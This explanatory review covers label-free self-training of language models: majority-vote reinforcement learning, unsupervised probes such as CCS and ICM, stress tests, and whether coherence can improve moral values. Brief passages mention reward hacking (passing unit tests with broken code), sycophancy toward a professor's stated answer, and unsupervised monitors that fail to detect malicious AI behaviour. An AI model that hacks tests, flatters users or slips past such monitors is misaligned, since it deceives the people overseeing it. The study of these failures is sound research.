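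Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the answer did not later change on any of the 1,792 decided questions. Lin and colleagues also found that a model rarely recovered on problems where it had got worse.

Some methods try to slow this process. Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates when a vote is close, which reduces the damage from unlucky samples but doesn't help when a confident majority is wrong. While the flip rate is high, Lin and colleagues give a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Together with two other changes, this raised one model's average over four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5%.

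### New answers or more frequent ones?

Even with true rewards, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after this training. The trained models did better with few samples but worse with many. Distillation from a stronger teacher, unlike reinforcement learning, could add new lines of reasoning.

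Pass@k rewards guessing when k is large. Ten random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 94% of the time. A model that varies its answers therefore has an advantage over one that has settled on a few, even if it reasons no better. Guessing matters less for proofs and programs, which are hard to get right by luck.

Critics also have evidence that the limit isn't fixed. Tomihari and Sato cite a 2025 study in which Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer, and it beat the original even when both could take many samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can also surpass the original if it is trained with a curriculum, which controls the problems it is given as it learns. Yue and colleagues' finding is best read as a common result of ordinary training.

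The evidence that training on a model's own votes produces new answers is much weaker. He and colleagues conclude from the comparison with 1,024 votes that TTRL lets a model solve a broader range of problems. Beating the vote doesn't show this, because the right answer may already have been common among the model's votes without winning. The share of newly learned problems is a more direct measure, and Lin and colleagues found it was only 0.7%.

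Majority voting also steadily reduced the number of different answers a model gave to each problem, while training on true rewards kept that number much higher, according to *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026). A method that masks the outcome during training kept more variety without labels, and its pass@k results were competitive with those from true rewards.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a method that rewards unusual reasoning to preserve variety. Any response that agrees with the majority still earns a higher reward than any response that disagrees, so the method can preserve different ways of reaching the majority answer but cannot favour a correct minority over an incorrect majority.

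### Checks from outside the model

A program that runs code or evaluates a formula can break this cycle, because its verdict doesn't depend on how confident the model is or how many responses agree. A vote rewards all 64 responses if they give the same wrong answer, but a sound checker would reject them.

Such checks work best when a solution is hard to find but easy to test. For example, finding a formula for an integral can be difficult, but a program can test a proposed formula by comparing numbers at several points. Proof checkers similarly test mathematical proofs written in a formal language.

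He et al. studied a case between outside checking and self-training. In Countdown, a player must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 2, 3 and 4 to make 14 (2 + 3 × 4). Two pretrained Qwen3 models proposed solutions to 4,000 of these puzzles, then judged each solution by following a written list of checks. Both models learned much more from these verdicts than from a confidence reward. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, as the models found wrong solutions that passed their own checks, but then recovered.

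He et al. group this with external rewards, but the model still gave the verdict, so the result shows the benefit of an easy check rather than an independent one. The result also depended on the model's ability to follow the instructions. The smaller pretrained model learned with only one of two versions of the checklist, while its instruction-tuned counterpart learned with both and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

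Combining outside checks with votes can also help. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), a model first practised on corpus tasks chosen for their relevance to the target problems, then trained on its own votes on those problems. The two stages together gave better results on every mathematics benchmark than either stage alone.

A model can't learn from a problem through GRPO if none of its responses pass an outside check, because GRPO relies on differences in reward and the responses all get the same one. A program can also only check what someone has specified. It can confirm that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 14, but not that this was the right calculation for a word problem.

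## Tests where the most salient concept is not the intended one

Without an outside check, a model can label data confidently and consistently by the wrong concept. Suppose someone wants to know which political comments are factually correct, and the comments also differ in political leaning. Labels based on leaning can be as consistent, and as easy to predict from one another, as labels based on the facts. This is the identification problem. Many labellings of the same data have the properties that a self-training method selects for, and nothing in the method indicates which one people want.

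A consistency rule can leave every possible set of answers open. A hundred yes-or-no questions produce 200 statements, one for each possible answer, and there are 2²⁰⁰ ways to label those statements true or false. Requiring exactly one true statement per question reduces this to 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, one for every possible set of answers.

### Contrast-consistent search and its claim

The problem first came up with contrast-consistent search (CCS), the older method that ICM outperformed. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to recover a model's knowledge even when its output is false. The method therefore uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, instead of its answers.

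CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone no longer separates them. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, then gives each text a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", training minimises the average over all pairs of

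[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, because a probe could otherwise minimise the first by outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues justified CCS by claiming that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. Over ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Zero-shot answers averaged 67.2% when the threshold was set to give equal numbers of each answer, and a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, one model's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%.

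However, the datasets were balanced, and the loss does not determine which of the two groups of answers is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, though they also described a way to choose between them that in principle needs no labels.

### Why the loss does not single out truth

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss equally well. For example, a probe could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, the lowest possible value, even though the probe's outputs would not depend on which answers are correct.

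A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. If the second term of the loss is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike, replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ reverses the answer to a question without changing the loss. Doing this for selected questions can turn any set of answers into any other with the same loss.

The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A simple probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may never find the others. The probe that training finds depends on how prominently the network represents each feature, which is what researchers usually mean by salience. Truth might be the most salient feature, but nothing about the loss is a reason to expect that.

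Farquhar and colleagues then tested what probes find in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance (50%), and many CCS probes sorted the reviews by the added word instead. Two standard methods that use no consistency rule did the same: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means, which divides them into clusters.

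In a less artificial version, the prompt stated that "Alice" thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. Earlier examples showed her naming the topics of texts correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for new texts about companies but remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means were mostly unaffected.

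Probes trained on true labels did well in all the experiments, so the right answers were still present in the activations, and the unsupervised probes failed because they selected a different feature. It is less clear that this feature represented Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe in the second experiment could get the same result by checking whether the word after Alice's name matched the last word of the text.

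Better consistency rules might not solve the problem. CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, which suggests that the consistency term contributed little. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter rules to exclude features like "Banana", but not the beliefs of a simulated person, since a person's beliefs have much the same logical structure as the truth.

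Burns suggested that only a few features would resemble truth this closely, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be that short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because researchers would need information from outside the consistency rule to pick the right one even from a short list.

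### The sun-poem test

Wen and colleagues answer this objection with mutual predictability. It rules out most of the 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, since nearly all of them look random, but it doesn't rule out labelling by political leaning or by Alice's opinion, which a model can infer very easily.

Wen and colleagues also designed a test that ICM should fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and the golden labels always preferred that poem. The task description asked only which poem was better. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than guessing.

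No method could have inferred this preference from the description, so the failure does not count against ICM in particular. But the test does show that predictable labels are not enough for ICM to find the intended concept. Labels based on a single word should be extremely easy to predict from one another, so the intended labelling would probably have scored highly if the search had reached it. The word "better" evidently led the search to different labels. An accuracy of 50% does not show what concept those labels followed, or whether they were reasonable judgments of poetry.

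Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can elicit only concepts that are salient to the pretrained model. They add that if developers used it to train an assistant on written principles, people would still have to check that the model interpreted those principles as intended.

### Competing features in more realistic data

The poem test concerned an unstated preference. Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt names the intended concept but another concept is more salient. Their stress tests also covered unbalanced training sets and questions without a definite answer, because earlier benchmarks had mostly avoided all three difficulties.

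The tests used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, which had to label each claim without reasoning first. The methods included zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts with random labels, bootstrapping, CCS and PCA. Another method, easy-to-hard generalisation, trained a probe on true labels for an easy task (judging which of two numbers is larger) and applied it to a harder one.

The study did not include ICM or fine-tuning. It used bootstrapping in place of ICM because bootstrapping needs less compute and Shrivastava and colleagues had found its labels similarly accurate. The results are therefore direct evidence about how models choose labels, but only indirect evidence about the effects of training on those labels.

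In the first test, the model compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers chose one of the two at random and gave it an extra feature. In one version, the user wrote, "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's answer. This tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with opinions in the prompt. In the other versions, the researchers added punctuation to the chosen solution or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

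The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by no more than five points, and a changed tense by no more than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is the most salient of the three features. This is plausible, but they infer a feature's salience from how much it lowers accuracy, so their explanation cannot yet predict which features will do so. A professor's opinion is also normally good evidence about a mathematics problem, and the model had no information showing that this professor was guessing.

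The other two tests used features that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political comments from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and in this version the comments' accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning. With a prompt about whether a comment was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, as intended. With a prompt about whether the comment was factually correct, nearly every method's labels still matched political leaning better. The only exceptions combined many PCA probes.

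The eight-billion-parameter model may not have known whether many of the comments were true, whereas a comment's political leaning is often obvious from its wording. Ignorance would explain the model's low accuracy on the facts, but not why its labels followed politics instead of varying at random. A model may be especially likely to apply a different concept when it doesn't know enough to apply the requested one.

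The results were similar for Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. These two datasets are the best evidence in the study that naming a concept in the prompt is not enough to make a method label by it, because the competing features were already in the data and nobody had inserted them. A method that ignores the prompt can still look reliable on a standard benchmark, because it produces the same labels as one that follows the prompt when the requested concept is also the most salient.

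### Unbalanced training sets

CCS should have particular trouble with unbalanced data because it subtracts separate averages for texts ending in "True" and texts ending in "False". If every claim in the training set is false, every text ending in "True" is wrong and every text ending in "False" is right, so the subtraction should remove the difference between right and wrong along with the difference between the two words.

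Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in a mathematics training set from none to all. When all the solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data, as expected. But when all the solutions were incorrect, they did about as well as with balanced data or better, which does not follow from the argument. The researchers call this surprising and do not explain it.

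The second dataset, Ctrl-Z, was closer to practical use. Each example was a series of ten computer commands, and the malicious series downloaded and ran a harmless imitation of malware. The researchers measured the chance that a method ranked a random safe series above a random malicious one, where guessing would score 0.5. This measure depends only on the ranking, so a badly placed threshold, as in the earlier example with 100 claims, cannot explain a low score.

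When the training sets were 99% or 100% safe, the only method to score above 0.75 was the easy-to-hard probe, which did not use them. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-weight model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Many methods did poorly even on balanced data. An online summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this to salient features such as text length. Safe and malicious examples had similar lengths, so ranking them by length would give a result close to chance.

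The dataset also has an unintended clue. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe examples and in none of the malicious ones. A method could have earned part of its score by recognising that model's style, so even the better results may overstate how well it detects malware.

### Arithmetic mixed with politics

In the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with normative political claims (claims about what ought to be the case), which have no factual answer. One of these claims was about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to all the political claims.

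They measured this with relative confidence. If G is the set of scores for mathematics and P the set for politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P, then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

Var is the variance, which is large when a method scores some claims very high and others very low. The table uses invented numbers to show how the measure works.

| Method's behaviour | Var(G) | Var(P) | μ_G − μ_P | Relative confidence |
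|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident on mathematics, unsure on politics | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 89% |
| Equally confident on both | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Mainly separates mathematics from politics | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10% |

Some methods were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, with scores above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. According to the team's summary, the methods were often at least as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics.

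The table shows two ways to get a low value. CCS got one largely by separating mathematics from politics, so we can learn little from its result about whether it was overconfident on political claims. Bootstrapping was more clearly overconfident. It judged the mathematics well, but after repeated rounds it labelled all the politically liberal answers correct.

The procedure probably made this outcome more likely. Its prompts allowed only positive or negative labels, whereas the supervised comparison used "indeterminate" for political claims. If the model's first labels slightly favoured liberal answers, the examples in the next prompt would have shown the same lean, and each round could have strengthened it. The labels would then have become easier to predict from one another, even though the political claims were no better supported.

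Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is not very realistic. School arithmetic and political argument look so different that some methods simply sorted the claims by source. This would be harder if the answerable and unanswerable questions were alike. They consider most of their other datasets much more realistic than those in earlier stress tests.

### Combining predictors and adding easy labels

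Canavan and colleagues hoped that if the most salient feature was wrong, a less salient one might be right. They combined 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or successive PCA directions. The simplest version added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the combination so far on more than half of the examples.

Combining PCA probes helped on LIAR but not on Civil Comments. There is no obvious reason why agreement between probes should generally indicate truth, since a feature that influences many of them will determine the vote even if it is unrelated to truth.

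Another version weighted each probe by how well it ranked the easy number comparisons. A probe that scored 0.9 received about 55 times as much weight as one that scored 0.5. The team also trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. These combinations sometimes did better than existing methods, but none did well on all the challenges.

Labels for an easy task bring in outside information, but they can only distinguish between concepts that give different answers on that task. Truth, expert opinion and popular belief all give the same answer on whether 70 is larger than 30, so thousands of such labels would not train a probe to follow a particular one of the three when they conflict. Adding other easy datasets made little difference in the team's early tests on mathematics problems with extra features.

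A third approach tries to remove the distracting feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the same concern that the most salient feature left after CCS subtracts the averages may not be knowledge. It groups similar activations and subtracts a separate average for each group. When Canavan and colleagues tried this method on the problems with a professor's opinion, accuracy barely improved.

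Even true labels can leave the concept ambiguous. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes for truth or deception on models playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. Many of the probes failed to tell true answers from false ones when both appeared under the same character's instructions.

The team then built three datasets in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, the instructions required answers in square brackets, and the team showed the model 7 + 6 answered as either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In the second, truth conflicted with the more probable answer, and in the third, with a character's private belief. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

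A new probe passed all three. Its training data included elementary facts and answers that conflicted with instructions, so truth and obedience no longer implied the same labels. This suggests that a few labelled examples on which the candidate concepts disagree may help more than many on which they agree. But someone has to think of the competing concept first and know the right answers to those examples.

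### Why failure can go unnoticed

In all these experiments, the researchers found the failure by comparing the labels with an answer key. They also used the key to help the methods, for example to choose which end of an unsupervised probe's scale counted as "true". Someone who needs an unsupervised method for a task that people cannot judge has no such key.

The remaining signs of success can all be present even when a method has learned the wrong concept. On the political comments, for example, labels that follow political leaning could be consistent, confident and stable from one run to the next. Testing the method beforehand on school mathematics would not expose the problem, because the intended concept is usually the most salient one there. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. They warn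 that if the method tracked the wrong feature, the error might stay hidden until it had catastrophic results.

Researchers can run some checks without an answer key. If probes that differ only in their random starting values give opposite answers, as some did in the "Banana" and company experiments, at least some of them must be wrong. Researchers can also insert a feature such as a professor's opinion and see whether the labels change. A method that fails this check is unreliable, but passing shows only that it resists the features someone thought to insert, and the most dangerous features may be ones that people cannot detect.

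## What each source of gain implies for judgments of value

Canavan and colleagues could compare a model's labels for the political comments with PolitiFact's verdicts. Many judgments of value have no answer key that all sides would accept, so it is unclear what it would mean for self-training to improve them. "Better at values" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

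### Four meanings of "better at values"

Suppose a model has to judge whether a landlord may turn away tenants because of their religion, in a town where 80% of residents think the landlord may.

| Meaning | What makes a label right | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what people approve | What most residents think | "Acceptable" |
| Applying a stated principle | The principle "treat applicants alike, whatever their religion" | "Unacceptable" |
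| Being more consistent | Agreement with the model's other verdicts | Either |
| Holding better values | Whether landlords ought to do this | "Unacceptable", if such discrimination is wrong |

What people approve of is a factual question that a survey could settle. Applying a principle is also largely factual once its meaning is fixed, and even someone who rejects the principle can apply it correctly. But to apply "treat applicants fairly", a model would first have to decide what is fair. Consistency can be checked without knowing the right answers, so a model that accepts refusing members of one religion but condemns refusing members of another can become consistent by condemning both refusals or by accepting both.

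The successes described so far mostly concern what people approve of. On Alpaca, for example, Wen and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the majority vote of four people. Mahbub and colleagues' survey labels also record opinions. Approval can differ from quality, and Wen and colleagues start from the worry that models learn to exploit flaws in human feedback.

They also propose a use that fits the second meaning, in which people would supply the values and self-training would teach the model to apply them. People would write a set of principles, and ICM would label which of two responses follows each principle more accurately.

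### When similar cases get different verdicts

Structure in the inputs can correct a label only if neighbouring inputs should have the same label, as theories based on expansion assume. Some moral judgments fit this assumption well. Changing a person's name, or the order in which someone hears two cases, should not normally change the verdict, but with people it often does. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites an experiment in which order and framing swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Training a model to ignore such differences would make it more consistent and might remove some mistakes.

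In other cases, one detail reverses the verdict. Changing "with" to "without" in "She took her neighbour's car with his permission" makes it a description of theft. A good language model will detect that change, but some moral cases are harder because people disagree about which details matter.

In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the philosopher Peter Singer discusses two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can throw a switch that diverts the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of throwing the switch but not of pushing the stranger.

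Some philosophers explained the difference by saying that the push uses a person merely as a means. A third case counts against this explanation. The switch sends the trolley around a loop that leads back to the five people, but the large stranger is lying on the loop and stops the trolley. Throwing this switch also uses the stranger as a means, yet most people think it would be right.

Suppose a learner corrects each verdict using the verdicts on neighbouring cases. If cases are neighbours when they have the same outcome, all three are neighbours, since in each one person dies and five live. Two of the three verdicts judge the action right, so a majority vote would change the verdict on the footbridge. If cases are neighbours when they involve using a person in the same way, the loop and the footbridge are neighbours with conflicting verdicts. If cases are neighbours when they match on physical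 contact, the footbridge has no neighbours and no verdict changes.

Choosing a measure of similarity therefore means taking a side in the moral dispute. Mohri and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation, because someone must first decide which inputs are equivalent. Few people would object to treating two names as equivalent, but it is a substantial moral question whether a person's nationality or an animal's species should affect a verdict.

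Moral and political texts may also cluster by camp, because people's views on guns, taxes and abortion often go together. A learner could then predict someone's position on one issue from their position on another without any evidence that the position is right. Bootstrapping may have done something like this when it labelled all the politically liberal answers correct. Even if one camp were right about everything, the clusters would not show which one.

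### Knowing what people value

Latent knowledge is a more promising source of gains. Pretraining text contains advice columns, court rulings, religious commentary and many arguments about how people should behave. A model that predicts such text well must have learned a lot about what people approve of and how they apply their principles. Self-training could plausibly bring out this knowledge, as it does for arithmetic.

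But knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. A swindler may understand a victim's hopes and loyalties better than the victim's friends do. A pretrained model is trained to predict the words of swindlers as well as honest people, so its knowledge of honesty does not imply a tendency to be honest.

Training can connect what a model knows about values to how it behaves. Wen and colleagues changed their unsupervised assistant's conduct by rewarding the responses labelled more helpful, harmless and honest. If they had used the same labels to reward the other response in each pair, they would have trained the assistant to behave badly. Self-training can improve the labels, but developers still decide how to use them.

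### Four statements about honesty

Wen and colleagues illustrate their scoring function with four statements, which a model has to label true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are short programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means getting code to pass even though it doesn't work. The consistency rule requires the first two statements to have opposite labels from each other, and the same for the last two, which reduces the 16 possible labellings to four.

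According to Wen and colleagues, labelling the four statements false, true, false, true scores highly. The model's concept of harmlessness covers both honesty and correct code, so the model can predict the label of the second statement from that of the fourth, and vice versa, and it assigns a higher probability to both being true than to both being false.

The reverse labelling, true, false, true, false, satisfies the logical rule just as well. It also fits a single concept, under which dishonest conduct is more harmless than honest conduct. To see what determines which labelling is more probable, suppose that 90% of the texts a model learned from favour honest conduct and 10% favour dishonest conduct. On each comparison, a text follows its general view with probability 0.95. For a second model, the two shares are swapped. The table shows the probability that each model gives to each permitted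 labelling. The most probable labelling is also the most coherent in Qiu and colleagues' sense.

| Labelled more harmless | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Lying and hacked tests | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Honesty and hacked tests | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lying and correct code | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both models follow the same rule and differ only in the associations they learned in pretraining, yet the most coherent labelling for one is the reverse of the other's. Mutual predictability might not even favour any one labelling here, because a model that had fully learned the rule could infer each label from the opposite statement's label in all four rows.

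Stricter logical requirements would not help, because any consistent moral ranking is still consistent when reversed. Suppose the rule also required that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Reversing all three comparisons puts C above B, B above A and C above A, which also meets the requirement.

Reversed factual beliefs usually lead to wrong predictions eventually. An engineer who believed cardboard was stronger than steel would expect the wrong bridges to stand. But someone with reversed values could agree with everyone else about which bridges will fall and who will be hurt, and disagree only about whether that is bad.

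The word "harmless" makes the example somewhat easier than most moral questions, because whether lying causes more harm than honesty is partly a question about consequences. The model's associations are evidence about those consequences and about how people use the word "harmless". They are much weaker evidence about whether avoiding harm should outweigh values such as loyalty or freedom.

Qiu and colleagues accept that the prior determines which values coherence favours. To favour good values, they suggest measuring coherence with a model that is already aligned, for example one trained on safety-focused data. This requires someone to have already judged that model's values to be good. They also warn that a small mismatch between the prior and what people want reduces accuracy only modestly, but can damage alignment by an arbitrarily large amount.

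### How many verdicts should be "wrong"?

The labels for the four statements can be balanced, because stating every comparison in both orders makes exactly half of the statements true. There is no evident way to do the same for separate verdicts, such as whether an action is permissible.

Suppose a model ranks 1,000 requests by how objectionable it would be to help with them. Even if the ranking is perfect, someone has to decide how many to refuse, and if that number is wrong, some verdicts will be wrong. For a factual task, developers could estimate the equivalent number from a correctly labelled random sample, but labelling a sample of these requests would require the same judgments that are in dispute.

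The problem is smaller for the first two meanings, because a survey can estimate what share of requests people would want refused, and people can apply a written rule to a sample of requests. But when the question is what an assistant really ought to refuse, choosing the share means choosing how strict to be. Using equal shares, as Shrivastava and colleagues did in their prompts, would mean assuming that half of the actions in the dataset are wrong.

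### The case from reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers also have no answer key, yet many believe that reflection can improve a person's moral views. Their main method resembles a search for coherence, and this is probably the best reason to think that self-training could teach a model to do more than predict approval or apply principles.

John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts from considered judgments, which a person makes when informed, calm and without a personal stake in the answer. The person looks for principles that explain these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together.

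In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (2010, first published in 1979), Daniels argues that a moral theory needs background theories, such as accounts of what persons are like and how societies work, as well as judgments and principles. These background theories need some support apart from the judgments that the principles are meant to explain, because otherwise they would only repeat those judgments in a different form.

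An equilibrium is narrow if a person only makes their existing judgments and principles consistent, and wide if they also consider rival principles, arguments and background theories. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives an example of reflection changing people's minds. Many people first think that rationing medical care by age is as unacceptable as rationing it by race. But everyone's age changes over their life, unlike their race, so a rule that treats the young and the old differently, if applied over whole lifetimes, need not leave one person worse off than another. Some people therefore come to accept rationing by age in some circumstances, while still rejecting rationing by race in all of them.

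Qiu and colleagues connect self-training to reflective equilibrium, which their theory is partly meant to formalise. They imagine a strong reasoning model working through all its pretraining data to find the most coherent view of the world. As a precedent, they say people recognised slavery as immoral because it was inconsistent with the idea of innate human rights.

The slavery example supports Qiu and colleagues' case less than it seems to. Someone who believes in human rights and also defends slavery can remove the inconsistency by giving up slavery, or by denying that enslaved people have those rights, as many defenders of slavery did. Coherence required a change, but choosing the right one also required the judgment that enslaved people's claims counted as much as anyone else's. Qiu and colleagues describe universal rights as a new observation that exposed the old ideology, but a moral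 idea is not an observation in the way a measurement is.

Existing self-training methods also leave out much of what philosophers mean by reflection. ICM starts with eight random labels instead of considered judgments, and the pretraining text that shapes its choices includes much that was written in anger, in haste or for money. ICM can change labels but not the principle in the prompt, and it does not weigh arguments for rival principles. At best, this resembles narrow reflective equilibrium. A model that reasoned at length about objections and could propose changes to its principles would come closer to wide reflective equilibrium.

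*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) makes a similar criticism of constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model critiques and revises its own responses using written principles. Brophy argues that the method already resembles reflective equilibrium, but that it uses the principles to correct the responses and never uses the responses to revise the principles. Brophy recommends revision in both directions and presents reflective equilibrium as a guide for the whole alignment process, including the people who run it. This is a more modest proposal than having a model find better values alone.

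### Can coherence turn prejudices into knowledge?

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that reflective equilibrium gives no reason to trust the judgments it starts from. A person may be very confident of a judgment that has no support. Making such judgments fit together produces a consistent set of prejudices, just as a novelist can write a consistent story.

Singer also explains where the untrustworthy judgments come from. In brain-imaging experiments by Joshua Greene and colleagues, areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" harms, such as pushing someone off a footbridge, than when they considered impersonal ones, such as throwing a switch. The minority who approved of the personal harms took longer to answer. Singer argues that our ancestors lived in small groups where violence was always at close quarters, so people evolved a strong aversion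 to pushing and hitting but none to throwing switches. This history explains why people judge the two cases differently, but it doesn't justify the difference. Singer acknowledges that Greene's results were preliminary and cannot prove a moral conclusion without further argument.

If Singer is right, moral and factual coherence differ in an important way, because people's moral mistakes may share causes. People may agree on moral questions because of a shared evolutionary history or, as Singer says of attitudes to suicide and abortion, because of centuries of Christian influence. Millions of writers would then make similar errors, and searching for coherence would reinforce those errors.

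Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the objection mainly applies to the narrow version. In a wide equilibrium, psychology and evolutionary theory count as background theories, so a person persuaded by Singer can discount the footbridge judgment and still follow the method. Singer replies that a method broad enough to let us reject all our ordinary moral judgments is "close to vacuous". According to Knight, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge but denies that the method is empty, because it still rules out declaring one class of judgments justified, or worthless, before the reflection begins.

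Defenders of reflective equilibrium also argue that its critics face the same difficulty. Brandt wanted people to choose principles based on desires that survive full exposure to facts and logic. But the society that may have distorted people's moral judgments has also influenced their desires, and facts and logic alone cannot remove that influence. Sandberg (2011) defends reflective equilibrium against Singer partly by examining the method Singer uses in *Practical Ethics*.

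Critics and defenders also disagree about whether moral judgments resemble observations. Critics say we can explain why eyesight is reliable but have no such explanation for moral judgment. Defenders reply that we also lack a causal explanation for mathematics and logic, yet still trust our judgments there. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but mathematicians from different cultures agree about proofs far more than people agree about morality.

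Defenders of reflective equilibrium show that nobody can reason about ethics without some starting judgments, but not that coherence turns bad starting judgments into good ones. Many don't claim that it does, because they offer reflective equilibrium as an account of when people are justified in holding a moral belief, not of when the belief is true. Knight concedes that someone with an unshakeable commitment to random killing might still hold it in equilibrium, and compares this person to a scientist who follows correct procedure but refuses to give up creationism. To conclude that self-training gives a model better values by making it more coherent, we would need to show that coherence does correct bad starting judgments.

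The method may also have more than one end point. Rawls accepted that the principles a person settles on may depend on where they start and how their reflection proceeds. Researchers could test this in a model by starting the search from different labels or changing the order of the questions. If the results differed, that would show that coherence alone does not determine the answer. Even a stable result might be a prejudice that the model returns to each time.

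### Three views of what a moral judgment is

Whether self-training could produce better values also depends on what would make values better. Philosophers give three main kinds of answer.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, self-training could in principle improve a model's moral judgments just as it improves its answers about history. People may have discovered moral truths and written them down, and a model may have learned more of them than it shows when asked directly. Some realists treat reflective equilibrium as evidence of moral truth. But a realist has to explain why the moral judgments in pretraining text should tend to be true, and Brandt and Singer doubt that they do. Even if those judgments do tend to be true, an improvement would be hard to verify without an agreed answer key.

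Constructivists hold that moral principles are correct because people would arrive at them through a suitable process of reasoning or agreement. In his later work, Rawls looked for "reasonable grounds of reaching agreement" among people with a certain conception of themselves and their society. Coherence matters more on this view, because reaching a reflective equilibrium can be part of what makes a principle correct. But the members of that society have to do the reflecting or be able to endorse the result. A model that became coherent by its own standards would at most be predicting where their reflection would end.

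Such a prediction could be very useful, and it would turn the question of which values are better into a difficult factual question. The answer would still depend on whose reflection counts. Singer objects that different societies could construct different principles, and that constructivism gives no basis for calling one set true and another false.

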